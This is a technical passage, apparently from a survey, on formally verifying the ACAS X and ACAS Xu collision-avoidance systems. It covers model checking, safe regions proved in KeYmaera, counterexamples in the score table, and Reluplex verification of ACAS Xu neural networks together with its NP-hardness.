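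PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, could load a simplified version of the model but not analyze it, and the researchers stopped the analysis after 10 minutes. PRISM also could not express the table's interpolation. The researchers therefore wrote their own tool. Because the model counts down in time, the probabilities at one second depend only on those at the next, so the tool needs to hold only one of the 40 time layers in memory. It also computes transitions as needed instead of storing them.

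The highest NMAC probability from any starting state was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. When the researchers assumed that the pilot always reacts immediately, it fell to 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all of the risk in this model therefore comes from slow or absent pilot responses. The researchers also examined split advisories, in which the system alerts, withdraws the alert and then alerts again. Switching directly from "climb" to "descend" carries a reversal penalty, and they suspect that the controller sometimes avoids it by issuing "clear of conflict" for a second in between. If so, the penalties have a loophole that a check of single advisories would not have revealed.

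Unlike simulation, model checking covers every state and path of the model. But the model is a grid, and the result depends on how fine that grid is. Averaged over starting states, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the same controller was 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ on a grid with 41 values per variable and 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ on a much finer one. Simulation without a grid, using 38.8 million samples, put it between 2.48 and 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% probability. The coarse grids overestimated the risk here, which is safer than underestimating it, but nothing guarantees that they always will.

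The grid also affected the design. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou expected the controller to become safer when they recomputed it on finer grids with the same penalties. It scored better on the overall objective because it alerted less, but its NMAC probability rose. To get a controller that was at least as good on every measure, they had to search for new penalties at each resolution.

Genin, Schmidt and colleagues took the same approach in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016). They computed the probabilities of chosen events, and the most likely sequences leading to them, from every state of their model. In both studies, the results depend on the probabilities assigned to the aircraft's motion. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's intruder aircraft changes its vertical rate at random, and they left modeling a more adversarial pilot to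 future work.

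## Proving safe regions and comparing the table with them

A safe region is the set of encounter states in which following a given advisory provably avoids an NMAC, however the aircraft move within stated limits. Unlike the results of simulation and probabilistic model checking, it does not depend on the probability the model assigns to each motion.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory split the problem in two. They first derived the safe region of each advisory without using the score table. Then they checked whether each cutpoint in the table lies in the safe region of the advisory that the table gives there. The proof of the safe regions covers the infinitely many flight paths that can follow, so the check at each cutpoint is only arithmetic. Because the regions do not depend on the table, the same regions work for later versions of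 it.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) contains the first published version of the method. The check of the run 13 table followed in the same year. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to advisories that a later advisory can correct. The FAA funded the work as part of the development of ACAS X. André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon had already proved the safety of other avoidance maneuvers, such as roundabouts in which aircraft circle past each other (Symbolaris, *Case Study*, a web overview of the group's work). Researchers designed those maneuvers with a proof in mind, whereas engineers optimized ACAS X for use in airliners.

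### What the model assumes

The proofs rest on four assumptions:

- The system knows the positions and velocities of both aircraft exactly.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. It does not turn, and its vertical rate does not change.
- Seen from above, the ownship also flies straight at constant speed. Only its vertical rate changes.
- The pilot starts to comply within a fixed delay and then accelerates toward the advised vertical rate at no less than a fixed strength. The standard values are 5 seconds and g/4 for a first advisory, and 3 seconds and g/3 for a strengthened one.

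Jeannin and colleagues defend the assumption of straight paths on the grounds that most planes fly straight most of the time. The assumption still excludes an intruder that has its own collision-avoidance system and reacts to the encounter.

The model represents an advisory as a sign $w$ and a target vertical rate $v_{lo}$. The sign is +1 if the pilot must fly at or above the target rate, and −1 if the pilot must fly at or below it. For example, "climb at 1,500 ft/min" is (+1, 1,500) and "do not climb" is (−1, 0). This covers 16 advisories. "Clear of conflict" needs separate treatment, and the model omits one advisory for encounters with several intruders.

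### From three dimensions to two

The intruder must not enter the puck-shaped volume around the ownship, which has radius $r_p$ = 500 ft and half-height $h_p$ = 100 ft.

Seen from above and relative to the ownship, the intruder moves along a straight line. It therefore stays in one vertical plane, and only the slice of the puck in that plane matters. If the line passes the ownship at a horizontal distance $n$, the slice is a rectangle with half-width

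$$s_p = \sqrt{r_p^2 - n^2}.$$

For $n$ = 300 ft, the half-width is 400 ft. If $n$ is more than 500 ft, the line misses the puck and no NMAC can happen at any altitude. So every encounter is equivalent to a head-on encounter with a puck of the same height and possibly a smaller width. The researchers also proved this equivalence by machine.

Four quantities remain: the horizontal distance $r$, the closing speed $r_v$, the intruder's height $h$ relative to the ownship, and the ownship's vertical rate $v$ relative to the intruder.

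### A parabola followed by a line

Suppose that the ownship receives a climb advisory and the pilot reacts at once. The weakest response that still complies is to accelerate at exactly the minimum strength $a_{lo}$ until the ownship reaches the target rate, and then to hold that rate. The resulting path, which the researchers call the nominal trajectory, is a parabola followed by a straight line. After $t$ seconds, the ownship has moved by

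$$(r_n, h_n) = \begin{cases} \left(r_v t,\; \tfrac{1}{2}a_{lo}t^2 + vt\right) & \text{if } 0 \le t < \dfrac{v_{lo}-v}{a_{lo}}, \\[2ex] \left(r_v t,\; v_{lo}t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}}\right) & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

The pilot may also climb harder, so the ownship can be anywhere on or above this path. No position above the path is safe for the intruder, except where the puck has no time to reach it. The intruder is safe if, at every moment, it is to the side of the puck or below it:

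$$\text{for all } t \ge 0: \quad |r - r_n| > r_p \;\text{ or }\; h - h_n < -h_p.$$

This is the implicit formulation of the safe region. It follows directly from the motion, but a program cannot evaluate it at billions of cutpoints because "for all $t$" covers infinitely many moments.

The explicit formulation describes the border of the region instead. Imagine an ownship that is descending when it receives the climb advisory. As the puck moves along the path, its bottom left corner draws the falling half of a parabola. At the lowest point, the bottom side of the puck adds a flat segment 1,000 ft long. The bottom right corner then draws the rising half of the parabola and, after it, a straight line. Each piece of the border gives one inequality without any "for all". For the straight line, the inequality is

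$$r_v h < v_{lo}(r - r_p) - \frac{r_v (v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}} - r_v h_p.$$

The researchers needed both formulations because they first tried to prove the explicit one safe directly and found this much harder than starting from the implicit one. Quantifier elimination algorithms, which remove "for all" from a formula, could in theory derive the explicit version automatically, but not in a reasonable time. The researchers therefore worked out the border by hand and then proved that the two formulations describe the same region.

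### A worked case

Take the earlier example of two level aircraft flying straight toward each other, with the advisory "climb at 1,500 ft/min", but let the pilot react at once. Then $h$ = 0, $v$ = 0, $v_{lo}$ = 25 ft/s and $a_{lo}$ = g/4, or 8.04 ft/s². The inequality for the straight line becomes

$$r > r_p + r_v\left(\frac{h_p}{v_{lo}} + \frac{v_{lo}}{2a_{lo}}\right) = 500 + r_v\,(4 + 1.55).$$

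Climbing 100 ft at the full rate takes 4 seconds, and accelerating to that rate adds 1.55 seconds, so 100 ft of separation exists after about 5.6 seconds.

If each aircraft flies at about 300 knots, the closing speed is 1,000 ft/s and the minimum range is about 6,050 ft, or about one nautical mile. At a closing speed of 300 ft/s, the minimum range is about 2,170 ft. If the intruder starts 5,000 ft away and closes at 1,000 ft/s, it comes within 500 ft after 4.5 seconds, when the ownship has climbed only 74 ft.

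A slow pilot changes the result a great deal. In the worst case the model allows, the pilot accelerates away from the advised direction during the delay. With a 3-second delay and a downward acceleration of g/3, the ownship is 48 ft lower and sinking at 32 ft/s when the pilot begins to comply. It doesn't get 100 ft above the intruder until 17.1 seconds after the advisory, and the minimum range at 1,000 ft/s is about 17,600 ft. If the pilot flew level for those 3 seconds, about 9,050 ft would be enough. The proof is valid for either pilot, but under the more pessimistic assumption, many more advisories are classified as unsafe.

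The same approach covers "clear of conflict", under which the pilot may accelerate up or down by as much as g/3. Because ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second, "clear of conflict" is safe exactly when some advisory would still be safe if issued one second later.

### Differential dynamic logic and KeYmaera

An encounter mixes sudden decisions, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion. A system of this kind is called a hybrid system. Platzer's differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a language for stating and proving facts about hybrid systems. It describes a system as a small program:

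| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x := e$ | Set $x$ to the value of $e$ |
| $x := *$ | Set $x$ to any value at all |
| $?P$ | Continue only if $P$ is true; otherwise discard this run |
| $\alpha;\ \beta$ | Run $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | Run either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| $\alpha^*$ | Repeat $\alpha$ any number of times |
| $\{x' = f \;\&\; Q\}$ | Let $x$ change at rate $f$ for any length of time while $Q$ stays true |
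| $[\alpha]\,P$ | $P$ is true after every possible run of $\alpha$ |

For example, the formula

$$x \ge 0 \;\to\; [\,v := *;\ ?(v \ge 0);\ \{x' = v\}\,]\; x \ge 0$$

means that an object that starts at zero or beyond, and then moves at any speed that is not negative, never ends up below zero.

The theorem about ACAS X has the same shape. Write $C$ for the condition that the current state lies in the safe region of the advisory $(w, v_{lo})$. With an immediate pilot response, and leaving out conditions such as $a_{lo} > 0$, the formula is

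$$\begin{aligned}
C \;\to\; [\,(\; & (\,?\text{true} \;\cup\; (w := -1 \cup w := 1;\ v_{lo} := *;\ ?C)\,); \\
& a := *; \\
& \{r' = -r_v,\ h' = -v,\ v' = a \;\&\; wv \ge wv_{lo} \,\vee\, wa \ge a_{lo}\} \\
)^*\,]\;\; & (|r| > r_p \,\vee\, |h| > h_p).
\end{aligned}$$

The encounter starts in the safe region of some advisory. On the first line, the system either keeps that advisory or picks any other whose safe region contains the current state. On the second line, the pilot picks any acceleration. The aircraft then move for as long as the pilot complies, meaning that either the vertical rate already meets the target or the ownship is accelerating toward it at $a_{lo}$ or more. The star means that these steps repeat any number of times. The last line states that no NMAC happens.

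Since the choices are arbitrary, a single proof covers every compliant pilot and every sequence of safe advisories. The puck size, closing speed and accelerations are symbols rather than numbers, so the proof also covers all their values.

Proving a statement about a loop requires an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after each repetition. Here the safe region is the invariant. If the intruder is outside all the space the puck can still pass through, it will also be outside that space a moment later.

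The researchers carried out the proofs in KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X, theorem provers for dL. A person chooses the steps, and the program checks that each one follows from the rules of the logic. This leaves statements in real-number arithmetic, which Mathematica decides by quantifier elimination. Quantifier elimination becomes very slow with many variables, and these proofs have 18, so most of the human effort went into simplifying the arithmetic.

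### The comparison with run 13

A first trial tested the previous version of the table, run 12, on 4,461,600 head-on states in which the system had not yet issued an advisory. With an immediate pilot response, 44,306 of these states, about 1%, failed the safety condition. In 11,524 of the failures, the intruder was already too close for any advisory to pass, but in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have passed.

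For run 13, Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648,591,384,375 cutpoints, once with each of two pilot delays:

| Pilot delay | Safe or unresolvable | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 633.4 billion (97.7%) | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| None | 633.0 billion (97.6%) | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |

The 97.7% figure includes both safe cutpoints and "unresolvable" ones, where no advisory passes the condition, so it does not measure how often the aircraft are safe. The researchers counted a cutpoint as a counterexample only if the table's advisory failed the condition and another advisory would have passed it. This is a sensible way to judge the table's choices, because no table could do better at an unresolvable point under the same conditions.

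The 2016 paper reports the two groups separately, for about 196 billion cutpoints at which the previous output was "clear of conflict". With a 3-second delay and accelerations of up to g/3, it found 14.95 billion counterexamples (7.6% of this smaller set) and 11.59 billion unresolvable points (5.9%), which leaves about 86% safe. These percentages are not probabilities either, because the grid is unevenly spaced and many of its states hardly ever occur in flight.

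### Two counterexamples and what the developers changed

In one counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft/min and the intruder, 1,200 ft above it, is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 180 ft/s, so they will pass each other in about 22 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, they cross in altitude after 12 seconds and the ownship passes about 1,000 ft above the intruder. But the table issues "do not climb". The ownship levels off after gaining another 155 ft, and the intruder keeps descending and passes within 67 ft of it vertically, so the advisory causes an NMAC that would not otherwise have happened.

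The researchers inspected the table and found that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of the horizontal timing. As a result, the ACAS X developers began to improve the timing components. According to the 2016 paper, the developers had also found a very similar case in simulation, so simulation can reveal this kind of fault too.

The other counterexample misses the required vertical separation by only 0.16 ft. The aircraft are 150 ft apart horizontally and closing at 20 ft/s, with the intruder 1,000 ft above the level ownship and descending at 3,000 ft/min. The table issues "clear of conflict". In the worst case, the ownship climbs for one second before receiving "descend at 1,500 ft/min". The intruder descends faster than the ownship and enters the far edge of the puck more than 30 seconds after the start, with 99.84 ft of vertical separation instead of the required 100. An immediate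 descend advisory would have avoided this. In flight, though, ACAS X could also strengthen the descent to 2,500 ft/min during those 30 seconds, which the comparison leaves out.

The 15 billion counterexamples were too many to examine one at a time, so the researchers sorted some into categories and turned them into test encounters for the full system. They also discussed with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X, for instance as a prohibitive penalty in the optimization, an additional online score or a runtime monitor.

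### Points between the cutpoints

The proofs hold at every point of the state space, but the comparison covers only the cutpoints. Between cutpoints, interpolation can produce an advisory that is not the best one at any corner of the cell. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the tables, not a verification.

The researchers planned to check whole cells. For each advisory, a program would determine whether the advisory is unsafe anywhere in the cell and whether interpolation can make it the best one anywhere in the cell. If no advisory meets both conditions, the whole cell is safe. If one does, the cell may still be safe, because the advisory may be unsafe in one part of the cell and best in another, so the program would divide the cell and check each piece. The program could make these checks by solving a series of convex optimization problems, which computers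 solve efficiently, but it would raise some false alarms.

Checking only the corners of a cell is not always enough, even if every corner has the same advisory. The researchers had expected it to be enough for such cells. The border of a climb region dips at the bottom of the parabola, so a point between two safe corners can be unsafe if the cell is wide. The 2016 paper still lists guarantees for interpolated values as future work.

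### Advisories that a later one can rescue

The original condition requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. But ACAS X often issues a mild advisory early in an encounter, such as "do not climb", and strengthens or reverses it only if the danger grows. When the researchers presented their results, the ACAS X engineers regarded many of the counterexamples as false alarms. Tests of the full system supported the engineers' view, since a later advisory resolved many of the encounters.

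The 2016 paper therefore introduces a weaker condition. An advisory is safeable if it is safe, or if later advisories can still make it safe. The construction has three steps:

1. Suppose that the pilot follows the first advisory for a limited time $\varepsilon$. Upper limits on acceleration and vertical rate, typically g/2 and 10,000 ft/min, now accompany the lower ones, so the ownship stays between a lowest and a highest path.
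2. For a climb advisory, continue the lowest path with the strongest available climb, and the highest path with the strongest available descent.
3. Accept the advisory if the intruder stays clear below the whole lowest path, or clear above the whole highest path.

The researchers proved this condition in KeYmaera X as well. It is sufficient but not necessary, because it fixes the follow-up advisory in advance. ACAS X chooses the follow-up later, based on how the pilot responded, and can therefore keep the aircraft safely apart in some encounters that fail the condition.

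The new comparison covered 16 combinations of delay and acceleration limits and took about 8 days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. With the pilot complying after 3 seconds, a second advisory taking effect after 5, and accelerations of up to g/3, the number of counterexamples fell from 14.95 billion to 277.7 million. Across all 16 combinations, the number ranged from 31.6 million to 898.7 million. Most of the original counterexamples therefore came from assuming that the first advisory lasts forever.

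The remaining ones deserve more attention, because in these states no later advisory is certain to correct the first. In one such state, the intruder is 300 ft above the ownship and 1,500 ft away, closing at 90 ft/s. The ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min and the intruder at 3,000 ft/min. The table issues "maintain descent", which the pilot follows from the fifth second, and a second advisory can take effect only from the seventh. The strongest descent available is 2,500 ft/min, which is too slow to get away from the intruder, and by then it is too late to climb. If the table had issued "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 ft/min" at the start, the ownship could still have avoided the intruder.

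### Intruders that maneuver

A real intruder may turn, climb or level off, so Cleaveland and colleagues replaced the hybrid system with a hybrid game, in which the ownship and the intruder make separate decisions. Their language, differential game logic, adds one operator, $(\ldots)^d$, to dL. The ownship's pilot makes the choices inside this operator and tries to avoid an NMAC, while the proof must cover every possible choice outside it. The formula $P \to [\alpha]\,\neg\text{NMAC}$ then means that the ownship has a winning strategy, a way of choosing its accelerations that avoids an NMAC whatever the intruder does.

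If the intruder can accelerate vertically by at most $c$, the ownship's winning strategy for a climb advisory is to accelerate upward at $a_{lo} + c$ until it reaches the advised rate relative to the intruder. Its upward acceleration relative to the intruder is then always at least $a_{lo}$, so the old formula for the safe region remains valid. The ownship does not need to know the intruder's acceleration, which matters because ACAS X tracks only position and velocity, but it must be able to accelerate harder than the intruder. In VerticalCAS, the intruder may accelerate at up to $g/8$, so the pilot would have to use $3g/8$, 50% more than the $g/4$ that ACAS X expects after a first advisory.

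The intruder may maneuver horizontally by changing the closing speed at any time to any value between zero and a maximum. This covers turns and changes of speed, but not an intruder that turns around and chases the ownship. The safe region must now hold for every closing speed in that range. In the level worked case, this changes nothing because the fastest approach is the worst. If the ownship is still descending when it receives a climb advisory, a slower intruder may be more dangerous because it can arrive just as the ownship reaches its lowest point.

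These theorems give a weaker guarantee about the pilot's response than the earlier ones. The original proof covers every response that complies with the advisory, but the game proof shows only that a successful response exists. A pilot who complies with the advisory by accelerating at the standard g/4 may still fail to avoid a maneuvering intruder.

The proofs also grow quickly. The proof for the simplest game had 163 steps and took 18 seconds to check. The proof for the version with safeable advisories and an intruder that maneuvers vertically had 2,782 steps and took about 23 minutes. Cleaveland and colleagues left the combination of safeable advisories with horizontal maneuvers for future work, and they did not repeat the comparison with the score table.

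### Turns instead of climbs

ACAS Xu can tell an unmanned aircraft to turn, but the vertical regions don't apply to turns. By 2019, researchers had used those regions to verify neural networks but had no equivalent for turns. Adler and Jeannin (2019) began to develop one in *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs*.

In the model, the ownship turns along a circular arc of radius $R$, through an angle of less than 90 degrees, then flies straight. A circular buffer of radius $r_p$ surrounds it. During the turn, the buffer covers a curved band between the radii $R - r_p$ and $R + r_p$, and afterwards a straight band of width $2r_p$. An obstacle is safe if it is outside both bands and outside the buffer at the starting point. At 200 ft/s and 1.5 degrees per second, the turn radius is about 7,640 ft. With a 500 ft buffer, the curved band lies between 7,140 and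 8,140 ft from the center of the turn.

The result is much weaker than the vertical one because it assumes that the intruder stands still, like a building or a hovering drone, and that the ownship responds immediately and perfectly. The region also requires a known angle at which the turn ends, but ACAS Xu advises a turn rate without a final heading. Adler and Jeannin proved the implicit region safe in KeYmaera X but had not yet finished the machine proof that the explicit region matches it. To address the response and heading problems, they proposed a safeable version, with bounds on the path during the delay and the sharpest possible turn afterwards.

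### Automating the geometry

Each new maneuver required a new border and a new proof that the border matched the implicit formulation. This took hundreds of hours, and much of the work was the same from one paper to the next. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), by Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, replaces this work with an algorithm that takes a convex polygon and a planar path made up of finitely many smooth pieces, and returns an explicit safe region.

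The algorithm generalizes what the researchers did by hand for the puck. The region's border consists of sides of the polygon and paths that its corners trace. The direction of travel determines which corners are "active", or tracing the border at that moment. For the puck's lower border, the active corner is the bottom left one while the path slopes down and the bottom right one while it slopes up. Where the active corner changes, the corner paths alone would leave a notch out of the region, so the algorithm adds the whole polygon at that point. Kheterpal and colleagues proved that the result always matches the implicit formulation, so users do not have to prove it again for each maneuver.

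They compared their program with cylindrical algebraic decomposition, the standard general method for quantifier elimination. On the parabola-and-line path from the ACAS X work, the two took similar times when all the quantities were numbers, and the new program was faster when more of them were symbols. For a drone that turns along an arc and then flies straight, the new program finished every version in less than a minute, while the general method finished only the fully numerical one, even when it ran overnight on a machine with 128 GB of memory. On a longer path of arcs and lines, the general method finished no version, and the new program failed only when the polygon was a hexagon with symbolic dimensions.

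The method does not allow the polygon to rotate as it moves and cannot handle circles, so the drone example uses a hexagon in place of the round buffer. The hexagon must contain the whole circle for the result to be safe. The algorithm automates the geometry, but because the path must be known in advance, someone still has to prove, as Jeannin and colleagues did in KeYmaera, that a pilot with some freedom in how to respond never leaves the safe side of that path.

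## Reluplex: exact checks of a network's answers

Jeannin and colleagues could check the ACAS X table one cutpoint at a time because it has finitely many cutpoints. A neural network has none and gives an advisory for every combination of real-valued inputs, so a verifier has to reason about a whole region of inputs at once. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an exact way to do this and applied it to prototype ACAS Xu networks. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Other methods solved weaker versions of the problem. One considered only regions so small that no unit switches on or off inside them, and another replaced the region with a finite set of points.

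### Turning a property into a search

To prove that a network behaves correctly for all inputs in a region, the verifier searches the region for a counterexample and must show that none exists.

Programs for this kind of search, called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, already existed. An SMT solver takes a set of formulas and determines whether any values of the variables make all of them true. It returns either "satisfiable", along with the values, or "unsatisfiable". In verification, the formulas describe a violation of the required property, so "unsatisfiable" means that no violation exists.

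One of the ACAS Xu properties is that the network advises "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. In these prototype networks the lowest score wins, so the network violates the property if some other advisory scores as low as "strong right" or lower. There are four other advisories, which gives four searches. The one for "clear of conflict" contains the conditions

$$250 \le \rho \le 400, \qquad 0.2 \le \theta \le 0.4, \qquad y_{\text{clear}} \le y_{\text{strong right}},$$

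along with limits on the intruder's heading and the two speeds. Here $\rho$ is the distance in feet and $\theta$ is the direction of the intruder in radians, measured to the left of the ownship's nose.

The network itself also has to become a set of formulas. Katz and colleagues give each unit two variables, $z$ for its value before the max operation and $a$ for its value afterwards. A linear equation ties $z$ to the outputs of the previous layer, and a ReLU constraint ties the two variables together:

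$$z = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + b, \qquad a = \max(0, z).$$

Everything except the ReLU constraints is linear. Without them, each query would be a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) likewise states that the activation function determines how hard it is to answer questions about a network's inputs.

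### Why splitting every unit fails

An ordinary SMT solver can express a ReLU constraint as an "or" between the unit's two states, on ($z \ge 0$ and $a = z$) and off ($z \le 0$ and $a = 0$), and try both. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, it may have to solve one linear program for each of the $2^{300}$ on-off patterns. Katz and colleagues report that the number of linear programs also becomes unmanageable in practice, so the approach works only for very small networks. Optimization software that represents each choice by a variable equal to 0 or 1 has a similar problem.

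### Letting ReLU constraints break and repairing them

Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex") delays these choices as long as possible. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs.

The simplex method keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable. The equations express some of the variables, called basic, in terms of the others. The solver can change a non-basic variable directly, then recompute the basic ones from the equations. If a basic variable is out of bounds, the solver swaps it with a non-basic variable that still has room to move. This swap, called a pivot, only rearranges the equations. For example, $y = a_1 + a_2$ might become $a_1 = y - a_2$. The solver can then move the out-of-bounds variable back within its bounds. If no non-basic variable has room to move in the necessary direction, the problem has no solution. If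 every variable is within its bounds, the current values are a solution.

Reluplex applies the same idea to the ReLU constraints. During the search, $a$ may differ from $\max(0,z)$, just as a variable may be out of bounds. The solver works in this order:

1. It repairs variables that are out of bounds, using the simplex steps.
2. When all variables are within bounds, it picks a broken ReLU constraint and repairs it, either by setting $a$ to $\max(0,z)$ or by setting $z$ to $a$. If this pushes other variables out of bounds, it goes back to step 1.
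3. If the same constraint has needed repair too many times, the solver splits on it. One branch of the search assumes $z \ge 0$ and the other assumes $z \le 0$.

Katz and colleagues chose the limit of five repairs by trial and error. They proved that the procedure is sound and complete. It is complete because, in the worst case, the solver can split on every unit, which leaves linear programs that the simplex method can decide. However, their program uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could in principle make an answer wrong.

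### A query with the answer "yes"

A network with one input and two units is enough to show the procedure:

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x).$$

For positive $x$ only the first unit is on, and for negative $x$ only the second, so $y$ is the absolute value of $x$. (Katz and colleagues, whose example this is, say its output equals its input, which is true only when $x$ is not negative.) The solver receives five relations: $z_1 = x$, $z_2 = -x$, $y = a_1 + a_2$, and the two ReLU constraints.

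Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and we want to know whether $y$ can lie between 0.5 and 1. All values start at zero.

| Step | $x$ | $z_1$ | $a_1$ | $z_2$ | $a_2$ | $y$ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is below 0.5 |
| Set $y$ to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $y \ne a_1 + a_2$ |
| Set $a_1$ to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $a_1 \ne \mathrm{relu}(z_1)$ |
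| Set $z_1$ to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $z_1 \ne x$ |
| Set $x$ to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $z_2 \ne -x$ |
| Set $z_2$ to −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The solver stores the mismatch in each equation as an extra variable that must equal zero, so it can treat a violated equation as a variable out of bounds. It returns "satisfiable", with $x = 0.5$ as the solution, without having to split.

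### A query with the answer "no"

Now let $x$ lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Can $y$ reach 1.5?

Repairs alone do not settle this, because each one breaks something else. If the solver sets $y$ and $a_1$ to 1.5, then $z_1$ and $x$ must also be 1.5, but $x$ cannot exceed 1. If $x = 1$, the first unit contributes 1 and the second would have to contribute the remaining 0.5. But $z_2$ is then −1, so the second unit must output 0. Considering the units separately does not help either, because each can output up to 1, which would allow a sum of 2.

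After enough failed repairs, the solver splits on the first unit:

- **First unit on.** Then $x \ge 0$ and $a_1 = x$. Since $z_2 = -x$ cannot be positive, the second unit outputs 0. So $y = x$, which is at most 1.
- **First unit off.** Then $x \le 0$ and $a_1 = 0$. Since $z_2 = -x$ cannot be negative, the second unit outputs $-x$. So $y = -x$, which is again at most 1.

Neither case allows 1.5, so the query is unsatisfiable. The solver has therefore proved that $y$ stays below 1.5 for every input in the range. It needed only one split for two units, because fixing the first unit also fixed the second. Trying every on-off pattern would have required solving four linear programs.

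### Keeping the number of splits down

In a large network, the solver looks for this effect systematically by tightening bounds. If a variable is a weighted sum $z = \sum_j c_j v_j$, and each $v_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, then

$$z \ge \sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, l_j + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, u_j.$$

For example, suppose $z = 2v_1 - v_2$, with $v_1$ between 1 and 2 and $v_2$ between 0 and 1. Then $z$ is at least 2 − 1 = 1, so the unit is always on and the solver can replace its ReLU constraint with $a = z$. Each split narrows some bounds, and these narrow other bounds further along the network. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined whether each remaining unit was on or off.

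The solver also uses contradictions to skip branches. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current branch has no solution. The cause may be several splits back. For example, if a contradiction found after eight nested splits follows from the fifth, the solver can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once instead of trying their other branches.

Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, call the general approach lazy splitting. They argue that it works because the solver represents ReLUs directly. A general solver receives the same constraint already broken into an "or" of linear formulas, without the information needed to identify which choices it could postpone. Katz and colleagues expected the approach to carry over to other piecewise linear layers, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional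 networks, a type common in image processing.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it. The problem here is to decide whether a given ReLU network maps some input in one given region to an output in another.

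Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is in NP because a suitable input serves as a certificate, which can be checked by running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out a gap in this argument. Inputs are real numbers, and the original proof doesn't show that a suitable one is short enough to write down and check quickly. They instead use the network's on-off pattern as the certificate. Given the pattern, the rest is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. This also closes the original gap, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution always has one of reasonable length.

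The proof that the problem is hard translates 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem gives a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the problem is whether some assignment makes every clause true. An example from Sälzer and Lange, with the variables renamed, is

$$(A \text{ or } B \text{ or } C) \text{ and } (\text{not } A \text{ or } B \text{ or not } C) \text{ and } (\text{not } B \text{ or } C \text{ or } D).$$

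Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A network can compute "not $A$" as $1 - A$, and it can compute a whole clause with one ReLU unit:

$$\mathrm{or}(p,q,r) = 1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - p - q - r).$$

If $p$, $q$ and $r$ are all 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If any of them is 1, the value inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so the result is 1. The network's output $y$ is the sum of the three clauses' values, so the formula has a solution if and only if $y$ can reach 3. Setting $A = 0$, $B = 1$, $C = 0$ and $D = 1$ achieves this. Changing $D$ to 0 makes the last clause false, and $y$ drops to 2.

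The network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, and these would ruin the translation. If every input is ½, every clause adds up to 1.5 and outputs 1, whatever the formula. The proof therefore needs an extra part that accepts only 0 and 1. The one in the original paper does not work, because, as Sälzer and Lange show, it accepts every number from 0 to 1. Their replacement requires that

$$\mathrm{relu}(x - \tfrac12) + \mathrm{relu}(\tfrac12 - x) = \tfrac12.$$

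The left-hand side is the earlier example network with its input shifted by ½. It computes the distance between $x$ and ½, which equals ½ only when $x$ is 0 or 1. The theorem was never in doubt, and Katz and colleagues corrected this part of their proof in a later version.

### What the hardness result implies

No algorithm can solve every problem of this kind quickly unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Any exact verifier will therefore probably take far too long on some networks.

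This result does not imply that a particular trained network is hard to verify. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles and have one input per logical variable, while the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. The result also does not apply to methods that sometimes stop without an answer.

The problem stays NP-hard under other simplifications of the network. Sälzer and Lange show this for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and for networks in which every weight and bias takes one of only three values. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves the corresponding hardness result for the simplest kind of safety property, that a single output never exceeds a threshold. According to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights.

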